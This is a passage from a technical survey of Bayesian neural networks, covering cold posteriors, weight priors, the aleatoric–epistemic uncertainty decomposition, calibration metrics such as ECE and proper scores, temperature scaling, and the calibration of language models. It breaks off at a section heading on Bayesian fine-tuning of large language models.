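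Rescaling the prior did not fix this. The cold posterior effect appeared at every prior variance tested, and it was stronger in deeper and wider networks. The subset experiment by Noci and colleagues also suggests that the prior contributes to the effect, because the log likelihood grows with the number of examples and the log prior does not, so the prior matters most when data are few. They found the same pattern in a toy problem with two clusters of points, where the best boundary was a straight line and the ordinary posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the cold one.

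Izmailov and colleagues viewed Gaussian priors more favourably. Over a wide range of prior variances, short Hamiltonian chains beat ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. On the reviews, a logistic prior, which has heavier tails, had an NLL of 0.304 and an ECE of 0.024, against 0.311 and 0.029 for the Gaussian and 0.317 and 0.025 for a mixture of two Gaussians. All three accuracies were between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the details of the prior on the weights.

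These results are compatible with those of Noci and colleagues, who found that the prior caused problems on small subsets of the data, because Izmailov and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples. A strange prior may be harmless when there is enough data to outweigh it. The practical risk is greatest with little data, which is also when people most want a Bayesian method.

A more recent case comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with no data. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict how much future reward each action will bring. On four small video games, without data augmentation, colder posteriors scored higher, even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at T = 1. The prediction errors followed neither the Gaussian distribution that such methods assume nor the logistic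 one that others had proposed, so the likelihood was wrong. The Gaussian prior also fitted poorly, since the weights of trained networks had heavier tails. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, improved the scores, and a prior learned from other tasks improved them further. However, the scores measure how well the agent plays, not whether its probabilities are calibrated. Matching the prior to the weights of trained networks is a reasonable heuristic, but it does not establish the right prior, because those weights reflect the optimiser as well as the task.

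### Heavier tails and other priors

The evidence for heavy-tailed priors in image classification is mixed. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues found in 2021 that these priors improved fully connected networks and reduced their cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, heavy-tailed priors removed the effect but improved performance less. Priors with correlated weights improved convolutional networks but left the effect in place. A prior can therefore remove the cold posterior effect without giving the best predictions.

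Some newer priors are designed to produce sparse networks. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) divide a shared amount of prior variance in random proportions among the weights entering each unit. With suitable settings, a few weights get most of the variance and the rest stay near zero. They report competitive predictions with far fewer effective weights, and the clearest advantages on fairly small data sets with correlated inputs. They link the prior to cold posteriors through the earlier findings on heavy tails.

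Other researchers specify the prior over functions instead. Tran and colleagues (2022), as described by Arnstad and colleagues, adjust the weight prior until the functions it generates resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. The user can then state beliefs about how smooth the function is or how much it varies, which are easier to judge than beliefs about single weights.

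## Separating ignorance from disagreement and noise

If a Bayesian network gives a skin lesion a 0.5 probability of being malignant, all the sampled networks may have output 0.5, or half may have output nearly 1 and half nearly 0. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of her best estimate of 20% because she has little data. The 50% is aleatoric uncertainty, and her doubt about the 20% is epistemic. The distinction matters to someone who could collect more data before deciding, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It also doesn't matter for calibration, which compares only the final probabilities with the outcomes.

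### The entropy split

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes it is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if both have 0.5. Write p_w for the class probabilities from a network with weights w, E for the average over the posterior, and p̄ = E[p_w] for the posterior predictive. Because p̄ is the average of the p_w, its entropy is

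H(p̄) = −E[Σ p_w(y) log₂ p̄(y)]

Adding and subtracting E[Σ p_w(y) log₂ p_w(y)] turns this into

H(p̄) = E[H(p_w)] + E[KL(p_w || p̄)]

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions, E[H(p_w)]. The epistemic part is the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to the averaged prediction, which is zero only if all the networks agree. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the average amount that learning one would reduce the entropy of the other.

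| | Every network says 0.5 | Half say 0.99, half say 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the networks | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Suppose a laboratory tests another lesion that looks exactly the same. If every network predicted 0.5, the result favours none of them, and the prediction stays at 0.5. If the networks were split, a malignant result raises the posterior probability of the group that predicted 0.99 from 0.5 to 0.99. The next prediction is then 0.98, and the total entropy drops to 0.14 bits. A benign result lowers the prediction to 0.02 and reduces the entropy by the same amount. More data of this kind therefore help only if the networks disagree. If they all predict 0.5, the doctor needs a different kind of information about the lesion, such as a blood test.

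### The variance split for regression

In regression, each network predicts a mean μ_w(x) and a noise variance σ²_w(x), and the law of total variance gives

Var(y | x, D) = E[σ²_w(x)] + Var[μ_w(x)]

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. In the one-weight model they were 0.25 and x²/21. For an ensemble of two networks with means 3 and 5 and noise variances 1 and 3, they are 2 and 1.

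A network that learns its own noise variance can report ignorance as noise. The usual loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so where the fit is bad and the predicted variance is high, training does little to improve the fit. Gillis and Trappenberg mention reweighted losses that correct this. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) instead estimates the noise separately from the weights. With the same sampler, this gave a lower calibration error than learning the mean and variance together, at every training size tested.

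### Which data would reduce it

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that mutual information can contradict the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. His counterexample can be adapted to lesions. Suppose all the training photographs show adults, and the model considers it equally likely that a certain mark in children is always malignant or always benign. The mutual information for a child with this mark is 1 bit. A million more photographs of adults would leave it at 1 bit, but one labelled photograph of a child with the mark would reduce it to zero. If an average of one training photograph in a thousand showed such a child, a thousand photographs would still leave 0.37 bits on average, because there is a 37% chance that none of them would show one.

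So we have to specify where "more data" would come from. Aleatoric uncertainty needs a similar qualification, because it is irreducible only for the given inputs and model. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses questions that leave out part of what the asker meant. If a question about a sports final omits the year, the recorded answers vary, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether the missing year or real randomness caused the variation. More training examples would not help in either case, but asking for the year would help if its omission was the cause.

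### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and can be a poor measure of ignorance. Suppose a model knows nothing about the rate θ at which a type of lesion is malignant, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The total entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If the model were instead certain that θ is either 0 or 1, with both equally likely, the mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum, even though the model has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues think complete ignorance should score highest.

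But 0.28 bits makes sense as the amount of uncertainty that data can be expected to remove. Under the uniform belief, even unlimited data would leave, on average, 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the next lesion, because most values of θ don't settle the answer. Mutual information measures this expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer, not the degree of ignorance about θ.

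Some of the formal criticism is also weaker than it looks. Wimmer and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief, and to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average. Moving a uniform belief's probability to the two ends, half to each, is such a spread, so the two requirements contradict each other if every spread must strictly raise the measure. They are also mistaken that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads this way. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, and because entropy is concave, spreading lowers the average and leaves the total unchanged. Their example compares beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it doesn't support their claim.

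Mutual information depends on where in the probability range the networks disagree. Networks that predict probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.007 bits, while networks that predict 0.02 and 0.12, which are just as far apart, have 0.031 bits. This may help explain a failure that *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) demonstrates with Monte Carlo dropout. On artificial data with much more noise on one side than on the other, mutual information underestimated epistemic uncertainty on the noisy side.

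Their most serious practical objection is that the aleatoric part depends on what the model has yet to learn, because it is an average over networks that may all be wrong. If a kind of lesion is always malignant, its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but a model with the uniform belief estimates it at 0.72 bits. Someone who read this as irreducible noise might stop collecting data too early.

### A poor posterior gives a poor split

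The results of both formulas depend on how the networks are sampled. In the one-weight model at x = 10, the epistemic variance is 4.76 under the exact posterior, 0 for an ordinary deep ensemble and 9 for dropout at a rate of 0.1. A single network always gives zero, but *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* points out that this shows only that one setting of the weights cannot express epistemic uncertainty.

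Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can depend on how the networks were trained. For example, suppose gradient descent fits the line y = a + bx to the single point (1, 1) with no weight penalty. Training changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at x is α²(1 − x)²/2. At x = 10, the variance is 40.5 for α = 1 and about 0.4 for α = 0.1, even though the data are the same and every line fits them perfectly.

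### Experiments on real networks

Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true noise doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data were added. In another test, the networks were trained to classify rectangles and then tested on irregular polygons. Nearly all the extra uncertainty was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose with the ensemble.

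In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made a larger comparison, applying the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, including dropout, ensembles and last-layer Laplace. The rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both give the images the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. They estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

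They also found that an ordinary network's score was nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.15) to the score from a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The detector was the best at recognising corrupted images but carried no information about how much human annotators disagreed. However, it had been tuned on the same kind and strength of corruption as in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

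*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the cause to arithmetic, showing that a small number of sampled networks cannot produce every combination of the two parts. Suppose the averaged prediction gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 and "cat" 0.99, for a total entropy of 0.081 bits. With five networks, disagreement is greatest if four are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives "dog" 0.05. Even then, mutual information, which measures the disagreement, is only 29% of the total.

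| Number of networks | Most disagreement possible | Largest epistemic share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One network gives "dog" 0.05 | 29% |
| 10 | One network gives "dog" 0.10 | 42% |
| 100 | One network gives "dog" 1.00 | 100% |

If a small ensemble is confident on average, most of its uncertainty will therefore be classified as aleatoric, whatever the real source. To see how much this matters, Christensen and colleagues trained image networks with 4 million to 41 million weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10, holding out three of the ten classes. The aleatoric part often detected images from the held-out classes better than the epistemic part, which should be the better signal for them. The epistemic share fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and rose with the number of sampled networks. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the arithmetic explains the whole decline, and they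 cite a 2025 proposal by Kirsch that a large network already averages over many internal predictors, so separately trained copies disagree less.

The results are better when the test is simpler or the two estimates have separate sources. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a regression study, epistemic uncertainty grew everywhere as the training data were cut, as it should. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from a separately learned ambiguity score. The epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors on all the paper's data sets, but the ambiguity score tracked human disagreement only if the training data included labels for it.

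All these experiments rely on stand-ins such as held-out classes, because nobody knows the exact posterior for a real image collection. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, have released 13 partly synthetic data sets with known posteriors, so researchers can directly compare estimated and true values.

### Other measures

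Some researchers keep the sampled networks and change the formula. In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues proposed averaging the KL divergence over all pairs of networks instead of comparing each network with the average. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this measure as more sensitive but unstable, because it has no upper limit. If half the networks predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the measure is 3.2 bits. Changing these predictions to 0.999 and 0.001 raises it to 5.0 bits, while the mutual information only rises from 0.92 to 0.99. A pairwise version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, stays between 0 and 1. Neither measure resolves the objection about ignorance, since both still give two opposed certainties a higher score than a uniform belief.

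The variance split also works for classification, one class at a time. In the 0.99 and 0.01 example, the variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 is epistemic. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split and states that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues listed. The split does remove the dependence on location, but complete ignorance still does not score highest, because a uniform belief has an epistemic variance of 0.083 and two opposed certainties have 0.25.

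Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose replacing the distinction. They start from a decision and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under current beliefs. This is the variance if the task is to predict a number with squared-error loss, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is minus the log probability of the answer. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss from new data, which depends on the learning method and on how the data are collected. This answers Young's objection because the definition has to specify where the data come from.

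Suppose an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer a loss of 10, and half the networks give a 0.99 probability of cancer while the other half give 0.01. At the average of 0.5, the best action is a biopsy, with an expected loss of 0.5. Knowing which half was right would reduce the expected loss to 0.055. But if a missed cancer has a loss of 200, a biopsy is the best action even at a probability of 0.01. Settling the disagreement would then not change the decision, so the reducible part of the expected loss is zero, although the mutual information is still 0.92 bits.

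### The case for keeping mutual information

Bickford Smith and colleagues also offer a partial defence of the entropy split. They treat its two terms as estimates, made from limited data, of what would happen with unlimited data. On this view, the correlation between the terms comes from estimation error. The errors can be large, even in models simple enough for exact inference. For example, under a uniform belief about θ, the expected reduction in uncertainty from unlimited data is 0.28 bits, but the actual reduction is 1 bit if θ is 0 or 1 and zero if θ is 0.5.

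Mutual information has nevertheless been useful for choosing which examples to label next. In their experiments it worked better than total entropy, even though total entropy was often the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information more accurately estimates how much the next label will reveal about the weights, which is what matters when choosing one label at a time. This supports using it to rank examples, but not treating its value as the amount of uncertainty that more data will remove. The ranking also depends on the posterior approximation. In the ship-propulsion experiment by Foong and colleagues, choosing points by the uncertainty of a poor approximation was worse than choosing at random.

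## How calibration is measured

The same calibration tests work for a Bayesian network, an ensemble or a single trained network, because the tests use only the final probabilities and the outcomes. They need many predictions, because one outcome usually can't show whether a probability was correct. If a network gives a lesion a 0.8 probability of being malignant and the lesion turns out to be benign, the 0.8 may still have been correct, since about one in five lesions given that probability should be benign.

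### The top answer, each class and the whole prediction

Most studies of classifiers look only at the answer with the highest probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

P(top answer is right | its stated probability is p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. This definition lets errors cancel between classes. Suppose a network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.8 for 100 lesions, of which 70 are malignant, and gives "benign" 0.8 for another 100, of which 90 are benign. Of the 200 answers with 80% confidence, 160 are right, so the top answer is calibrated. But the network overstates the risk of cancer by ten percentage points for every lesion.

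Class-wise calibration rules this out. It requires that, for each class k, among the lesions that the network gives a probability s of belonging to class k, a fraction s do belong to it.

The strictest definition conditions on the whole list of probabilities. Suppose the network outputs "60% mole, 30% melanoma, 10% wart" for one group of lesions and "60% mole, 10% melanoma, 30% wart" for another group of the same size. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are moles, class-wise calibration for moles would miss the error, because the 60% is right on average across the two groups but wrong for each.

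Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, warn that researchers who adopt the top-answer definition don't always appreciate how much weaker it is than calibration of the full list of probabilities. The top-answer definition is popular partly because it is easier to test. With 1,000 classes, nearly every test image gets a different list, so there are almost no identical predictions to average over.

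### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A network rarely has exactly the same confidence in two of its top answers, so the usual test groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident.

Suppose a network makes 100 test predictions at two levels of confidence.

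| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so the two errors add up. But errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, so if a single bin covered the whole range from 0.5 to 1, its mean confidence would be 0.78, its accuracy would be 0.74, and the ECE would be only 0.04.

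Narrow bins can make a network look miscalibrated, because a bin with few predictions shows a gap between confidence and accuracy by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has confidences all close to 0.8 and is tested on 1,000 images. Its expected calibration error (ECE) should be zero, but it averages about 0.03 with ten bins of 100 images each, and about 0.10 with 100 bins of ten. If the confidences are instead all close to 0.99, and 99% of the answers are right, the ECE with 100 bins averages only about 0.02. A more accurate network can therefore look better calibrated just because it is more accurate, if ECE is measured with many small bins.

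In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Within one family, after they corrected the average confidence, ECE rose or fell with accuracy depending on the number of bins. Their main results use 100 bins of about 400 images each. In a bin of that size with 80% accuracy, chance alone produces an expected gap of 0.016 between confidence and accuracy. Chance gaps are smaller in bins with accuracy near 100%, but part of the ECE of about 0.018 reported for some networks is probably due to chance.

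A model that always predicts the base rate appears calibrated whichever bins are used. If 30% of lesions are malignant, a program that gives every lesion a 0.3 probability without looking at the photograph is perfectly calibrated under all three definitions. Bröcker (2008) makes the same point in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* about weather forecasts that always give the long-run frequency of rain.

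### Coverage of intervals

For numerical predictions, the simplest test is to count how many observations fall inside the model's intervals. The model is overconfident if its 95% intervals contain only 80% of the observations, and underconfident if they contain nearly all of them.

A model's intervals can have the right average coverage but be too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half, and the model gives an interval of plus or minus 4.9 around its prediction everywhere. The interval contains almost 100% of the observations at the less noisy inputs and 90% at the noisier ones, which averages to 95%. A single fixed interval that ignores the input can also have the right average coverage, so researchers usually report the average width along with the coverage.

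Many other measures exist, and their results often conflict. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 of them on 26 data sets and found that some gave contradictory results for the same correction. They warn that this lets authors pick whichever measure favours their method. They found two measures most dependable. One multiplies the average interval width by a penalty if coverage is too low. The other sorts predictions by predicted spread and compares that spread with the actual errors.

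### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster states q. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Summing over both classes, as in the earlier tables, doubles it.) Its expected value is

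p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p. The expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The table shows expected penalties for an event with a true probability of 0.7. In the last column, the penalty is the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer.

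| Stated probability | Brier score | NLL | Probability given to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

The last penalty keeps falling as the forecaster exaggerates, so it rewards overconfidence. NLL penalizes extreme exaggeration much more than the Brier score does. The error rate is 30% in all three rows. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes the error rate as proper but not strictly proper, since it depends only on whether the predicted probability is above or below one half.

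Proper scores also work when the target is a set of proportions, such as the proportion of people who give each answer, because the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities equal those proportions.

A proper score measures two things at once. In the example with 100 predictions, treat "the answer is right" as the event. The Brier score is 0.194, which splits into

0.007 (calibration) + 0.187 (refinement)

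The calibration term is the average squared gap, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05². The refinement term is the average of a(1 − a) over the predictions, where a is the accuracy of the prediction's group. It is low if the confidences separate answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong. *Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score obtainable by relabelling the groups, which here means replacing 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a similar split exists for every proper scoring rule.

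A model that assigned every answer a confidence of 0.74, the overall accuracy, would have a calibration term of zero and a refinement term of 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192. Its Brier score would therefore be 0.192, slightly better than the network's 0.194. The network separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but its miscalibration raises its Brier score by more than this separation lowers it. Correcting its two confidence levels would lower its score to 0.187, which is better than the constant model's.

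This split explains how NLL can improve while ECE worsens, as happened when Shen and colleagues combined five IVON runs. The combined predictions were less well calibrated, but they distinguished cases better, and this had the larger effect on NLL. Bröcker also shows that a better-informed forecaster always beats a less informed one on a strictly proper score if both are calibrated, but not necessarily if they aren't. NLL alone therefore can't show whether a method needs better information or just better calibration.

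For numerical predictions, the usual proper scores are negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is below z" over all thresholds z.

### Models that may abstain

In medicine a network can often pass difficult cases to a doctor. An accuracy-coverage curve shows how well its confidence picks them out. One sorts the test cases by confidence, lets the network answer only the most confident share, and plots the accuracy on those answers against the share answered. ("Coverage" here means the share of cases answered, not the share of observations inside an interval.)

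In the example, the network is 74% accurate if it answers everything and 80% accurate if it answers only the 60 cases where its confidence is 0.9. If its confidence contained no information about which answers were correct, the curve would stay flat at 74%. A model that gives every answer the same probability would also have a flat curve, even though its ECE can be zero.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't detect miscalibration. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 would leave it unchanged. But the user needs calibrated values to decide which cases the network should answer. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral to a doctor as a loss of 0.15. The network should then answer only if it has more than an 85% chance of being right. Going by its stated confidence, it answers the 60 cases at 0.9 and gets 12 wrong, for a total loss of 12. Referring all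 60 would have given a loss of 9.

Minderer and colleagues asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more in this setting. They compared two networks from one family, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost at all abstention rates up to 70%, and they found the same in the other families they studied. But the two networks differed about nine times as much in error rate as in ECE, so the result is little help in choosing between networks of similar accuracy.

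### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct a trained classifier's confidence is to divide all its output scores z by one number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

A value of T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them apart. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. The search has one dimension and takes a fraction of a second.

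In the running example, if the task has two classes, the best temperature is T = 1.51. It lowers the 0.9 confidence to 0.81, close to the true accuracy of 0.80, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, although 65% of those answers are right. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Part of the error remains because a single temperature can't raise some confidences and lower others.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, but it often corrects much of a real network's miscalibration. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues report that it cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried multiplying the scores by a full matrix and adding a constant to each, which has 10,100 adjustable numbers. Fitted on 5,000 images, this method raised the ECE to 0.255. When they instead fitted one multiplier per class, the multipliers were nearly equal, so the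 network's miscalibration was mostly overconfidence shared across classes.

A Bayesian method has to beat temperature scaling to justify its extra computation. For two classes, the linearised Laplace approximation also divides the score by a number, but this number grows with the variance of the score at each input. If the variance were the same everywhere, the result would be the same as temperature scaling, with more computation. The Laplace method can only do better if the variance is larger where the network is more overconfident.

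Comparing a Bayesian network with an unscaled network therefore doesn't show that the Bayesian part was needed. A fair test would apply temperature scaling to both, since ensembles and sampled networks can also be uniformly overconfident or underconfident. It would also need test inputs that differ from the held-out data, because a single fixed temperature works best when the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues assume.

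### Newer image networks

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.165 for a 110-layer network. More layers, wider layers, batch normalisation and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with worse calibration.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" offers a plausible explanation for how training with a proper score, such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), can produce a miscalibrated network. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% in a late phase while the test NLL got worse. A proper score doesn't prevent this because its guarantee concerns the expected score on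 new data, whereas training minimises the score on a finite set.

The trend had changed by 2021, when Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs without convolutions, were highly accurate and well calibrated. They also remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling. Within most model families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, so the researchers suspect that architecture matters more.

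In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer families of networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Before scaling, the older vision transformer looks much better calibrated than ConvNeXt, but afterwards ConvNeXt is slightly ahead. So most of ConvNeXt's initial error was uniform underconfidence, which a single number can correct. Two corrections with more flexibility worked even better on ImageNet.

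The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of image. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. So neither the 2017 finding nor its reversal is a good guide to how well a given network is calibrated today.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Measuring a language model's calibration requires deciding which responses count as the same answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question and used another language model to group them by meaning. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 70% of the responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

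One study tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four data sets. Base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Models given further training to follow instructions, including reinforcement learning, were not reliably calibrated. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering.

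Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that next-token training minimises a proper score. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in those cases. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes this prediction hard, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. They support the claim that training finds these improvements with only partial proofs and experiments.

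The loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this account. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the improper penalty from the earlier table with its sign reversed. If "Paris" has a 0.7 chance of being right, a model earns the highest expected reward by answering "Paris" every time. Actual instruction training uses more complicated rewards, so this can only be part of the explanation.

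Large corrections can be necessary. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a fitted temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.80. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as widely used and adds that training on human preferences can change a model's confidence substantially. A temperature fitted before such training may therefore be wrong afterwards.

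### Why a correct posterior is calibrated on average

The theoretical case for Bayesian calibration takes one line. Write r for the posterior predictive probability of an event, given the input and the training data. Suppose nature draws the weights from the prior and the data from the likelihood. Then r is the event's true conditional probability given everything the model has seen, and among all the cases in which r equals p,

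P(event | r = p) = E[P(event | input, data) | r = p] = E[r | r = p] = p

The first step averages over all inputs and data sets that lead to the same r. Bröcker gives the general result that every conditional probability is calibrated.

The average also runs over the prior. The earlier model has a uniform prior over malignancy rates θ from 0 to 1. After n lesions, k of them malignant, its probability that the next one is malignant is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after a single malignant lesion. Whether 2/3 is calibrated depends on the distribution the actual rates come from.

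| True source of the rate θ | Model's probability after one malignant lesion | How often the next is malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Either 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Only the first row matches the prior. The model is underconfident in the second row and overconfident in the third, although it applies Bayes' rule correctly in both. A hospital that sees one type of lesion has a single value of θ, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover its case.

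In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) use a different standard, under which a calibrated estimate must equal the long-run frequency when averaged over possible data sets. The estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2) fails this test because the prior pulls it towards one half. The raw frequency k/n passes, but after one malignant lesion it gives the next a probability of 1. They accept some bias to avoid such extreme estimates when data are few. Under the definition of calibration used here, avoiding these extremes does not conflict with calibration. If the rates really are uniformly distributed, a lesion that follows a single malignant one is malignant two thirds of the time. The Bayesian estimate is also 2/3, whereas the "unbiased" estimate of 1 is badly miscalibrated.

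More data usually correct for a wrong prior. If 90 of 100 lesions are malignant, the model's probability that the next one is malignant is 0.89. A wrong likelihood can cause errors that persist however much data the model has. Suppose the one-weight model assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when the true variance is 1. With unlimited data it learns the slope exactly, but its 95% intervals still contain only 67% of new observations.

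The one-line proof also fails for an approximate posterior, because its output is no longer the conditional probability given the data. The approximation's errors can make calibration worse, as fixing the weight did in the one-weight model, or offset errors in the model, as may have happened with Izmailov and colleagues' variational fit. Calibration can still be good without the guarantee. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on three synthetic data sets whose true class probabilities they knew, and all six were reasonably well calibrated on test data like the training data.

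## Bayesian fine-tuning of large language models

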